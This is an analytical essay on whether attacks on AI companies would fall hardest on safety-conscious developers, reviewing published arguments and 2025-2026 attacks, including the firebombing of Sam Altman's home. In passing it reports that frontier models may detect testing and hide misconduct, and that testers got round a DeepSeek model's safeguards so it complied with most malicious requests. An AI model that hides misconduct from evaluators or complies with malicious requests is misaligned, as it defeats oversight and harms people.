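# Why attacks would fall hardest on the most safety-conscious AI developers

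## The argument and its four premises

One argument against violence toward AI companies is that it would make an AI disaster more likely, even if the attacker hoped to prevent one. People who make this argument reason that the companies an outsider can most easily find and reach are well-known Western laboratories, which on the whole take more care over safety than their rivals. Damaging these laboratories would therefore help less careful companies or governments gain ground.

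The argument is meant for people who already fear advanced AI and wonder whether force might stop it. The question became pressing in April 2026, when Fortune (2026) and other outlets reported an attack on the home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI.

### Developers, safety teams and the fear of catastrophe

A frontier developer is an organisation that builds AI models at or near the highest current capability. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are hundreds of billions of numbers. Engineers write a fairly small piece of code that adjusts the weights until the model gives useful answers. According to *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, specialised chips are the most important ingredient in building frontier models. Their high price helps keep the number of frontier developers small.

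Nobody chooses a model's weights one by one, so nobody can read off from them what the model will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting the most advanced AI work, bases the bleakest version of the fear on this fact. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that AI systems may become good enough at AI research to design better successors, which may design better ones again, until the result is a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. Methods that controlled the weaker systems could then fail on the stronger one. Engineers normally learn from such failures, but humanity might not survive this one. He adds that testing beforehand gives limited reassurance, because the latest models can usually tell when someone is testing them and may hide their misconduct.

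Other people worry more about what humans will do with the technology. Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. The company warns that the Chinese government could have used such a system against American infrastructure if a Chinese company had built it first. The argument about attacks is relevant to anyone who thinks that a disaster has some real probability and that the leading developer's conduct affects that probability, even if they are less pessimistic than Yudkowsky.

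A developer's safety team tries to find and reduce these dangers. Its members might test whether a new model will help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, train it to refuse, look for signs that it deceives its users, and advise managers on whether to release it. This work can make a large difference. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, used a common technique to get round the safeguards on R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. The figures appear in Anthropic's paper, and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and wants tighter limits on Chinese access to chips.

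A safety-conscious developer is one that spends more than its rivals on preventing serious harm from its models and accepts more delay to do so. This is a low standard if the rivals do little. A company can meet it and still run risks that its critics consider reckless.

### Races and leads

Developers are in a race when each is trying to reach some capability before the others, and how close the others are affects how much delay each will accept. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has warned that such "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026). Axios also reported that Anthropic, which many observers had long viewed as the most safety-focused major developer, had just narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose a catastrophic risk.

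A developer's lead is how much sooner it reaches a given capability than the next developer. Outsiders have to estimate it from test scores. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail proprietary ones. It takes each open-weight model's score and counts back to the day when a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind by this count. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

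Most earlier estimates from 2026 are longer. The research organisation Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. A four-month setback would eliminate the shortest of these leads but only reduce the longest. The estimates are also uncertain because, as Raschka points out, the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

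### The field in December 2026

The leading developers are three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine evaluations of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into a single Intelligence Index. Its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third as of 18 November. First place can change within days. Another Anthropic model held it on 27 October, and a day later Artificial Analysis published *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are further back on the overall index, although models from both beat Gemini 4 Carbon on one test of office work, as did Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chinese open-weight developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, are some months behind the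 leaders. Little is publicly known about state programmes. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes pressure on both governments to bring frontier developers closer to the state.

### The premises

The argument rests on four claims:

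1. Some developers are more exposed than others, meaning that outsiders can more easily find and reach their people and premises.
2. The more exposed developers are, on the whole, the more safety-conscious ones.
3. Harm to them changes who leads, or by how much, and does not only slow everyone down.
4. A less careful leader, or a smaller lead for a careful one, makes a disaster more likely.

If the claims about exposure, care and leadership all hold, an attack sets careful developers back more than careless ones. If the claim about disaster also holds, that is a reason not to attack.

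A developer's exposure to attack depends partly on how well known it is. *Beyond Misuse*, an article in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, traces violence over new technologies from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in the 1810s, to the incidents of April 2026. In each episode, the attackers chose people and institutions that seemed responsible for the technology because of their visible role in it. The article suggests that AI may strengthen this pattern because automated decisions often have no identifiable human author, so anger falls on whoever is visible. The article offers a theoretical framework and does not test it against a representative dataset. If the framework is right, a company with a famous chief executive and a long record of public statements is more exposed than an obscure one, regardless of what each is building.

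The claim about care is qualified by "on the whole", so it allows for exceptions such as a careful developer that nobody has heard of, or a famous and careless one. Evidence that exposure and care are unrelated, or that more careful developers tend to be less exposed, would refute it.

In one variant of the claim about leadership, the ranking of companies stays the same. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a list of ways attacks could backfire, predicts that a crisis would promote executives who are comfortable with secrecy and fast decisions over cautious ones. A company could then stay at the front but lose the care that made its position worth protecting. This seems plausible, but the list offers no evidence that boards and staff would behave this way under threat.

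A careless leader and a short lead create separate risks of disaster. A careless leader may skip tests even when it has time to run them, while a careful one may want to run them but feel unable to because a rival is close behind. Anthropic describes the second danger, saying that in a neck-and-neck race companies feel pressure to release models without prudent checks and governments grow reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic is an interested party here too, since it uses the point to argue for policies that would preserve the American lead.

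A hypothetical example shows how the four claims work together. Two developers, Alder and Birch, are each building a model that could do great damage if released untested. Alder expects to finish in January 2028, six months before Birch. Its managers plan to spend four months of that lead on safety tests and release the model in May. Birch's managers plan two weeks of tests. Then an attack delays Alder by five months, so it finishes in June, only a month before Birch. Alder's managers must either cut their tests to a few weeks or let Birch release first. Either way, the first such model to reach the public has had far less testing than Alder had planned.

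The attack delays that first release by about two months, from May to July. Someone who values that delay more than the lost tests will reject the conclusion even in this example, which is designed to favour it.

Without any one of the four claims, the conclusion no longer follows:

- Suppose Birch is as exposed as Alder. There is then no reason to expect attacks to fall on Alder in particular, and both may slip by similar amounts.
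- Suppose Alder is exposed but no more careful than Birch. It then makes no difference to safety which of them loses five months. If Alder were the *less* careful of the two, the reasoning would even run backwards. Violence would be just as wrong, but this argument could not explain why.
- Suppose Birch gets its methods by copying Alder. When Alder slips by five months, so does Birch. The lead stays at about six months, and the public gets the same well-tested model later.
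- Suppose the tests are useless, because no known method could control a model of this power. The order of arrival then has no effect on the danger.

Yudkowsky's view is close to the last of these, and his own case against violence takes a different route.

### A strategic argument among others

This argument is strategic because it is about consequences. The moral argument, that people may not injure or kill others to get their way, does not depend on who would lead the AI industry afterwards. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". He explains that opponents of violence often focus on its ineffectiveness because that is not obvious, whereas almost everyone already agrees that violence is wrong.

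*Terrorism is bad actually* attributes much of terrorism's practical failure to people's moral reaction against it. People in a working society settle disputes by argument and leave force to the state, and everyone would be worse off if the supporters of every cause used violence. Most people understand this and punish those who break the rule, both by jailing them and by withdrawing sympathy.

There are other strategic arguments against violence. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that it would destroy the trust that critics of AI need from companies and officials. *You Can't Trust Violence* warns that it would give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent. A third argument is that violence would achieve nothing because of replaceability, the claim that if one researcher or company stops, others soon do the same work.

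Yudkowsky's case centres on replaceability, which fits the four premises only in part. If Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Yudkowsky writes, Google would fire and replace him. Google would then keep its position relative to its rivals. But if Google's founders closed down its AI research, Yudkowsky expects the researchers to leave for other companies, and in that case a rival could well take the lead. That would matter little to him, because he expects a superintelligence to kill everyone whichever company builds it, but it could matter a great deal to someone who thinks a careful developer has a fair chance of avoiding that outcome.

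## Who has made the argument, and in what form

The argument seems to have started as a case against shaming AI companies. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made that case in August 2022 on Astral Codex Ten. His readers kept asking why people who feared advanced AI were so friendly with the companies building it. He agreed this looked odd and compared it to a world in which Exxon and Greenpeace both belonged to a "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties.

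### The case against shaming

The readers had lawful hostility in mind, such as glaring at a friend who took a job making AI more powerful, or campaigning for rules strict enough to hobble the industry. Alexander ruled out anything violent or illegal at the start, calling it "the best way to lose 100% of your support immediately". He then discussed whether peaceful hostility would help.

He began by pointing out that people worried about AI had founded the leading AI companies, often because of that worry. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. The press greeted OpenAI as a company meant to stop AI from destroying the world. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers later left to start Anthropic, which they presented as even more careful. So in 2022 the leading companies were also the ones where safety was part of the culture.

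Alexander wanted the most safety-conscious companies to stay ahead, because a single team with a clear lead could study safety at its own pace and release nothing until it was confident. He argued that a shaming campaign would do the most harm to the companies "most capable of feeling shame", since their leaders might have second thoughts and their employees might grumble and quit. Companies just behind them that cared less about safety, such as Facebook (now Meta) and the business software company Salesforce, would then take the lead.

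He asked whether his readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044. When he turned to American regulation, which does not bind China, he added a third option, China in 2048. He expected OpenAI to try whatever half-finished safety methods existed by 2040, even if they took some extra time and money. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called warnings about existential risk "irresponsible".

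Alexander said that he had made these dates up and that different ones could defeat his argument. If the real dates were 2030 and 2060, thirty more years of research might produce safety methods so good that even a sceptical company would use them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a superintelligence built by OpenAI in 2040 would carry a 30% risk of disaster, and one built by Facebook in the same year would carry 50%. Suppose also that each further year of safety research lowers the risk by two percentage points, whoever builds the system. A Facebook system in 2044 would then carry a 42% risk, and one from an equally careless Chinese developer in 2048 would carry 34%, both higher than OpenAI's risk in 2040. The careless developer's system would be safer than OpenAI's only if it came more than ten years later.

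The eight-year gap that Alexander put between OpenAI and China now looks far too large. By Raschka's count, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the proprietary leaders in December 2026. If a change of leader delays AI by only months, the delay does little to offset the loss of care, which strengthens Alexander's argument. But even in 2022, he had limited confidence in the leaders' care. He wrote that Google had been stripping DeepMind of its autonomy, and he thought Anthropic would probably end up like the companies it was meant to improve on.

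Another of Alexander's reasons is close to the claim about exposure. He wrote that hostile campaigners would damage the companies socially closest to them and have a harder time damaging those further away. A company that hires from the AI safety community, and whose staff have friends there, will notice its disapproval, while other companies may not. The campaigners would also put benefits at risk, since the friendly companies funded safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. AI researchers elsewhere, who were neutral or well disposed towards safety work, might come to see its supporters the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

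### Slowdowns that fall on the careful

Other writers extended the worry from shaming to slowing AI in general. Katja Grace summarised Alexander's view in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* as a fear that a slowdown would mostly affect the United States while people elsewhere sped ahead, though she disagreed with him. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that strategies for slowing AI were likely to "disproportionately penalize safety-conscious actors".

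Shah gave the example of public pressure leading to limits on the computing power available to companies that are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The limits might catch companies that talk openly about AGI and employ teams to make it safe. A company that dismisses the idea of AGI and says it only makes powerful tools might escape, even if its systems are much the same. The harm comes from the wording of the rule, so better wording could prevent it. A limit that applied above a fixed amount of computing power would catch both companies, whatever they called their work. Shah's own employer is among the companies that the badly worded rule would catch.

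*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, a 2023 essay, helps to explain why some slowdowns have this flaw and others do not. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and timelines are forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive.) The essay sorts slowdowns by whom they affect:

- A government ban applies to everyone, or at least to a large group "not selected for caring about AI risk".
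- A voluntary pause affects only the organisations that are worried enough to join it.
- Individual withdrawal affects only worried people, such as a student who decides against a career in AI or a researcher who keeps useful findings secret.

The essay mainly argues against individuals leaving the field because they worry about AI. If everyone who worried left, other people would still build it, with fewer colleagues urging caution. There would be less safety research, because many safety researchers work at the companies that take the risk seriously. Those who continued elsewhere would have less computing power and less access to the newest systems. Governments would also be less likely to act, because they give weight to what leading AI researchers think, and the leading researchers would then be people who weren't worried.

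The benefit would be some delay, and the essay leaves readers to judge how much. One reader replied that these drawbacks were real but that the depleted companies would also make less progress. He added that experts disagree strongly about whether even the most cautious developer could be cautious enough.

### From shame to violence

Alexander's argument and the 2023 essay were about shame and withdrawal, not violence, and extending them to violence is harder than it looks. Shame only affects people who care what their critics think, and withdrawal only removes people who are worried. Both slow people down only if they care, so it is almost true by definition that the harm falls on careful people.

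Unlike shaming, injuring employees or burning buildings harms a careless company as much as a careful one. If attacks do fall mostly on careful developers, it must be because those developers are easier to find and reach for some other reason. They might be more famous, or have offices in countries where anyone can walk up to the door. That is an empirical claim that could be false, whereas Alexander's claim about shame needs very little evidence.

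Two comments on the internet forum LessWrong made a different argument. They were replies to someone who asked in 2023 why violence against AI laboratories, including cyberattacks, was taboo even among people who thought the laboratories might cause human extinction. One commenter asked readers to imagine something like the Troubles, the decades of armed conflict in Northern Ireland. Each side would build AI for fighting and make it as powerful as it dared. Nobody would bother much with safety, because it gives no advantage over an enemy. Another commenter thought that "violence helps unaligned AI more than it helps aligned AI". This person predicted that driving research underground would slow it down but make an uncoordinated race to superintelligence all but certain.

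Both comments predict that violence would make AI less safe, but neither prediction depends on which developers are most exposed to attack. Even if attackers reached every developer equally, the secrecy that followed could damage safety work more than other AI work. Safety researchers learn a lot from sharing results and letting outsiders test their models, and a company that fears attack may stop doing both. It is hard to say how far this would go, because the comparison with Northern Ireland assumes a long conflict between organised sides, and a single attack by one person might change very little about how companies work.

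Others in the discussion argued that the big laboratories were replaceable. One thought they stood out only for having bigger computers, and that without them the rest of the world would reach the same point about a year later. That would count against violence, but it would also undermine the argument about careful developers, because the leading companies would be interchangeable with whoever came next.

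The questioner objected that disruption only needed to slow the companies while governments negotiated. Someone replied that a very successful cyberattack might delay a company by a week and set diplomacy back by years. Those figures are guesses, but the comparison is the right one, because an attack meant to gain time for a treaty fails if it delays the treaty more than it delays the technology.

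### The closest thing to a full statement

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* comes closer to the argument than anything else in wide circulation. It was online by March 2026, before the attack on Altman's home. Most of its eighteen points concern the damage that violence would do to critics of AI, but several concern the kind of people who would end up building it. As well as promoting less cautious executives, it predicts, attacks would have these effects:

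- Talent and money would move to "more secure locations".
- The stigma of violence would put off the researchers who care most about safe development, and the field would fill up with people who are comfortable taking risks. The list expects this to last for decades.
- Companies would cancel outside audits and end protections for whistleblowers. Colleagues might treat an employee who raised concerns as a security threat.
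- Leaders who feared for their lives would hurry to deploy their systems, hoping that a technological advantage would make them safe.

The prediction about recruits relies on the same mechanism as Alexander's argument, in which the more careful are more likely to drop out. A cautious young researcher may well be reluctant to join a cause that people associate with violence, while one who never worried about AI has no such concern. Careful and careless companies would both be affected, since they recruit from the same field. Careful companies might be hurt more if they depend on cautious recruits to staff their safety teams.

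Relocation gives the argument less support. *Rejecting Violence* does not say that the more secure locations would belong to less careful developers. A company might move its own staff to a better-guarded office, where they would continue the same work and the company's position relative to its competitors would not change. Showing that attacks harm careful developers most would require the further claim that people and money tend to move to careless companies or secretive governments.

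The list has also had little hostile scrutiny. One reader complained that essays of this kind get poor feedback because people who favour violence are unlikely to correct them. The author replied that two AI systems had checked the text for mistakes. One of them suggested adding the strongest case for violence. The author reasonably declined, fearing that people would quote it out of context, but this left the list untested against that case.

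No prominent essay appears to combine all four premises. Alexander argued that the leading companies were the careful ones, that hostility would make them lose their lead, and that a careless leader would be more dangerous, but he was writing about shame rather than attacks. *Rejecting Violence* is about attacks, but it never says that the careful laboratories are the easiest to reach, or even that some laboratories are more careful than others. The full argument is therefore reconstructed from parts that different people wrote for different purposes.

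The argument was also largely missing from the response to the April 2026 attack. David Krueger, who accuses AI companies of recklessly endangering everyone, condemned violence in *You Can't Trust Violence* because it would provoke a backlash. *Terrorism is bad actually* and Mowshowitz's essay also oppose violence for other reasons. *Taking political violence seriously*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz, complains that the arguments its author had seen all focused on how ineffective individual acts are.

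The gap may exist because anyone who uses the argument has to say something good about the companies, at least compared with their rivals. A critic who has spent years calling OpenAI reckless can hardly object that an attack on it would set back the more careful developers.

### Yudkowsky's argument from replaceability

In his April 2026 essay, Yudkowsky says a lot about why violence would fail but almost nothing about who would lead afterwards. He looks for a bottleneck, something scarce enough that losing it would stop AI, and finds none that an attacker could remove.

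If a government ruined one AI company, the same amount of computing power would go into AI as before. Nvidia, which designs the chips most developers use, can sell everything it produces, so other AI companies would buy the chips that the ruined company would have bought. Researchers are replaceable too, because none of them holds a secret that the rest cannot do without. Yudkowsky writes that if the person about to make the next discovery never made it, somebody else would make a different one a few months later.

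He contrasts this with campaigns in which partial success helps. Closing one coal-fired power station leaves less carbon dioxide in the air, even if all the others keep running. But shutting down 5% of AI research, he argues, would slightly delay everyone's death rather than prevent 5% of the deaths. The delay would be less than 5%, because the pace of research is not proportional to the number of researchers. He concludes that only a ban that applied everywhere could prevent the disaster, and that individual violence cannot bring about such a ban.

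Yudkowsky thinks violence would help one political movement more than the other. Before and after the attack, some accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, taunted people who fear extinction from AI for not turning violent. He infers that the accelerationists expected to gain from violence. An attack would discredit the people asking for a ban, while the AI industry would carry on much as before. This resembles the argument about developers, except that the harm falls on campaigners rather than on the careful company.

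Some people inside the industry also believe in replaceability. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates part of a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek who specialises in kernels, the low-level programs that make a model run efficiently on its chips. Liu expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within a year, but he keeps working. He writes that if he slacked off or deliberately held up a model's training, other companies' models would still develop and would end his career in exactly the same way.

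Yudkowsky says that AI researchers often tell themselves something like this, and that it is true whether or not it excuses them. Liu's post is weak evidence that it is true, since he has an obvious motive for believing it. But the post does show that the idea can keep worried researchers in jobs they might otherwise leave, because it makes resigning, like violence, look pointless.

### Whether the two arguments fit together

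Replaceability is mainly about when dangerous AI arrives, while the argument about careful developers is about who builds it. Both can be true, depending on what exactly is replaceable. The invented developers from the previous section can illustrate this. Alder plans to finish its model in January 2028, test it for four months and release it in May. Birch expects to finish in July and test for two weeks. Suppose an attack frightens several senior researchers into leaving Alder.

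- Alder may find equally good people within weeks. Both companies then keep to their schedules, and the attack has changed neither the date nor the builder.
- Alder may fail to replace them and abandon the project. Birch finishes first and releases its model in the second half of July. The world has waited about two months longer for a model with far less testing behind it.
- The researchers may join Birch and help it finish by the start of April. Its barely tested model then comes out in the middle of that month, *before* Alder would have released a well-tested one. The attack has bought no delay at all.

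The argument about careful developers holds only if a careful company would struggle to replace the people it lost and other companies could take over its work. If the company could replace them quickly, an attack would not make it lose the lead. If no other company could take over its work, an attack would cause a long delay, which might outweigh the loss of care.

Yudkowsky says that impeding one company "does not change where AI is heading", which leaves open who gets there first. He also accepts that losing some research would delay the end slightly. The stronger claim that stopping one company changes nothing would, taken literally, contradict the argument, since stopping a company could change who leads.

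Someone desperate enough might think an attack is worthwhile if it buys even a little extra time. Yudkowsky would answer that violence damages the campaign for a worldwide ban, which he thinks is the only thing that could work. A different objection is that attacks would fall hardest on careful developers, so a less careful one may end up building the AI after the delay.

That argument will convince only people who think it matters who builds the AI, and Yudkowsky largely thinks it doesn't. He grants that Anthropic seems to be trying to behave well with its Mythos model, but he writes that AI founders, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, hold their positions partly because they cannot see how hard the problem is. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Nate Soares, has a page called *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the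 lead?* The page's answer is that good intentions would not help, because an AI does not get its preferences from whoever is closest to it, and nobody understands these systems well enough to control their preferences.

Liu objects for a different reason. He thinks it matters who leads, and he especially does not want it to be Anthropic. He fears a future in which a few companies keep the best AI for a small minority and everyone else makes do with feeble versions, so he wants the most advanced systems to be open and cheap. Zhang calls his warning "shockingly forthright". Someone who shares Liu's fear could accept that attacks would weaken Anthropic but deny that this makes a disaster more likely, because the disaster they have in mind is a lasting Anthropic lead.

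The argument is strongest for people who are neither very optimistic nor very pessimistic. Suppose someone gives a careful developer a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe and a careless one 30%. If the careless developer replaced the careful one as leader, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall by 30 percentage points. It would fall by only one point for an optimist who puts the chances at 99% and 98%, or for a pessimist who puts them at 2% and 1%.

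Even a pessimist should take this seriously, though. *Rejecting Violence* points out that raising the probability of extinction from 98% to 99% would still be a catastrophic loss and would halve the chance of survival. But someone that pessimistic may also put a high value on a few more months of ordinary life, and the argument about careful developers cannot show that this is a mistake. It would have to rely on the replaceability argument, that those months are unlikely to come.

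## Whom attackers have reached so far

Past attacks show whom attackers chose and managed to reach, although nobody can directly measure the first premise, that some developers are more exposed than others. Between November 2025 and September 2026, researchers and news organisations described at least seven attacks in Europe and North America on AI or on the technology and people behind it. Only one of the seven hit a frontier developer.

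### OpenAI and Anthropic

Prosecutors say that on 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill the people inside. The firebomb set a gate on fire, but no one was hurt in either incident. According to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), the man was carrying a document about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, the document also listed AI company executives.

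California prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. He also faces federal charges of possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, the Associated Press (2026) reported. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, his public defender accuses prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case" into an attempted murder case. By July she was saying that he had acute psychosis at the time. On 8 July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

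The dispute over his state of mind affects how much we can infer from his choice of target. If the prosecutors are right, he travelled from Texas to kill the head of the best-known AI company, which suggests that fame makes a developer more likely to be attacked. If the defence is right, his choice may be a poor guide to whom anyone else would attack.

The evidence about Anthropic is weaker. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that violent threats against AI companies were rising (*The AI backlash has tech executives fearing for their lives*, reprinted in The Currency and Hindustan Times). According to the article, on 15 April, five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man at Anthropic's offices showed a security guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it. He said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without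 violence.

The man may have been making a threat, or may have believed he was passing on a warning. The seven attacks do not include the incident because it was not an attack, but it does suggest that Anthropic, like OpenAI, attracts people who are thinking about violence.

### Other companies, infrastructure and local officials

Most of the attacks hit people and organisations that do not build frontier models. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology violence at the University of Bath, describes many of them in *War Against Technology* (2026). He divides the targets into people who represent technology, such as executives and researchers, and infrastructure, such as data centres, power lines and railways.

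The largest loss Lubrano reports came in 2024, when an anarchist network called the Vulkangruppe sabotaged Tesla's car factory near Berlin. The factory stopped production for several days, and Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros. He attributes at least 13 attacks on technology infrastructure since 2011 to the network.

Five of the seven more recent attacks hit infrastructure, building sites or a local official:

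- In November 2025, anarchists set fire to the building site of an AI campus at a data centre near Paris. They accused the data centre company, Equinix, of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide.
- In January 2026, the Vulkangruppe cut off power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses in Berlin. It said that it wanted to disrupt the fossil fuel industry and the data centres that AI depends on.
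- On 6 April, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre project. Investigators reportedly found a note reading "No Data Centers", according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*.
- On 7 April, anarchists attacked the building site of a university technology centre in Pisa.
- At about the same time, anarchists in central France attacked electrical facilities that supply arms factories. Like the attackers in Pisa, they objected to the links between technology, research and war.

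The seventh attack took place in Montreal in September 2026. The police described smashed windows and graffiti on the outside of a building belonging to Mila, an AI research institute, though Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti*, calls it a ransacking. The vandals also damaged the nearby building of an AI company that Wilkins does not name. One of their slogans was "burn the data centers".

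Police believe about ten people took part, according to The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026). Police arrested a 25-year-old woman, and Wilkins reports that they later released her without conditions.

Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists calling for caution about AI. The vandals therefore damaged an institution with close ties to AI safety, much as we would expect if attacks fall hardest on careful developers. But Mila does academic research and is not racing to build the most capable model, so it had no lead over other developers that the attack could reduce.

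The attacks on infrastructure are also unlikely to change which developer leads. A power cut in Berlin has no obvious effect on which Californian company finishes its next model first. If a data centre serves several developers, damage to it would slow all of them, however careful they are. Lawful opposition seems to have delayed construction more than violence has. Wilkins reports that by mid-August the public backlash threatened about $130 billion of investment in American data centres.

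### Fame, nearness and grievance

No attacker seems to have chosen a target *because* it was careful about safety. Attackers may instead have chosen targets that were famous, nearby or connected to their grievance.

Fame is the most obvious explanation for the attack on Altman. Lubrano writes that people who attack representatives of technology often want to set an example for others to follow, which anarchists call "propaganda of the deed". More people hear about the example when the victim is famous. The document that police found on the accused man allegedly said that he "must lead by example" if he was going to encourage others to kill. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage's framework in CTC Sentinel (2026), in which anger at AI falls on whoever is most visible, would also predict an attack on someone like Altman.

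But less careful developers and their owners can be famous too. In spring 2025, anarchists called on one another to attack Tesla, and attacks on its dealerships followed in several European cities. The anarchists saw the company as a symbol of surveillance and of environmental damage presented as green innovation. At the same time, many people were protesting peacefully against Elon Musk's work for the US government. Few people would call Musk's xAI more careful than Anthropic. If fame attracts attackers, it can also attract them to the owner of a less careful developer.

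News coverage probably makes fame look more important than it is. In *A Silent Escalation* (2026), Lubrano points out that earlier attacks on researchers and executives attracted less attention partly because the victims were less prominent. Anti-technology extremists killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011 and wounded the head of an Italian nuclear engineering company in 2012, and neither man was nearly as well known as Altman. An attack on an obscure AI company might get only brief local coverage and never appear in a list of anti-AI violence.

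Nearness explains some of the other attacks better. The Indianapolis councillor had supported a project in his own city. The Vulkangruppe's attacks on Tesla and on the power supply were both in or near Berlin. In Montreal, the vandals struck as an AI summit was opening in the city, according to Global News' *10 people suspected of vandalism at AI institute in Montreal* (2026), so they may have been responding to the event. The man accused in the Altman case is an exception, since he allegedly travelled from Texas to California, though he stayed in his own country.

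Grievance as a motive fits the widest range of cases. Most attackers chose targets connected with what they were angry about, such as a local data centre, surveillance or the arms industry. These complaints have nothing to do with how careful a developer is about catastrophic risk, so someone who objects to a data centre's electricity use has no reason to spare or single out a developer with a large safety team.

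The attackers' grievances also differ, so the argument that attacks fall hardest on careful developers would sway only some of them. Of the seven attacks, only the one on Altman is clearly connected to the fear that AI will cause human extinction. An anarchist who wants to bring down industrial society will not mind if Anthropic loses its lead to xAI, and neither will a resident who wants to stop a building project. People who care how the race turns out seem to account for a small share of the violence so far.

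That share could grow. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study of American adults that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence. But very few people who say in a survey that they support violence ever commit any, and the association does not show that fear caused the support.

Public fear of AI may also make careful developers more exposed to attack. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) partly blames this fear on AI companies, whose executives have spent years warning that AI could help people build bioweapons, put huge numbers out of work or even cause human extinction. A company that takes these dangers seriously is likely to talk about them more than one that dismisses them, and the people it frightens may direct their anger at it. If so,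 careful developers would be more exposed partly because of their care, whether or not they were famous.

The attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives little support to the idea that attacks would fall hardest on the most safety-conscious developers. It happened in the same week that Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it described as too dangerous for public release, yet the target was Altman. The man accused of the attack had also reportedly suggested violence against technology executives months before the announcement, so he was already hostile to the industry.

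One attack on a frontier developer is too few to choose between these explanations. Suppose, for illustration, that two of the five leading American developers are careful and that attackers choose among the five at random. Each attack would then have a 40% chance of hitting a careful developer, and three attacks in a row would all hit careful ones about 6% of the time. Confidently ruling out chance would take several more attacks, all on careful developers.

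Attackers' motives are often uncertain as well. ISD, a research organisation that tracks extremism, counted 74 violent attacks and foiled plots in the United States in 2025 that had some link to extremism or online radicalisation. The motive was unknown or unclear in about half of them (*The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US*, 2026). The anarchist groups in Europe published statements explaining their attacks, but these are propaganda, and a group that attacked a site because it was easy to reach would probably still claim a political reason.

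Lubrano reports that there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology violence, and that researchers have often classified such attacks as anarchist or environmentalist. Reviewing old records might reveal uncounted attacks on technology companies. It might also show whether violence against AI is increasing or journalists have only started to notice it. RANE's *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (September 2025) cited only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on AI infrastructure.

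### Chinese and state developers

None of the attacks Lubrano describes was on a Chinese AI developer or a government AI programme. The argument implies this pattern if such developers are harder to reach, but fewer people in China may want to attack AI companies, or the authorities may keep attacks out of the news. Lubrano's account also concentrates on Europe and North America, so an attack in China could easily be missing from it.

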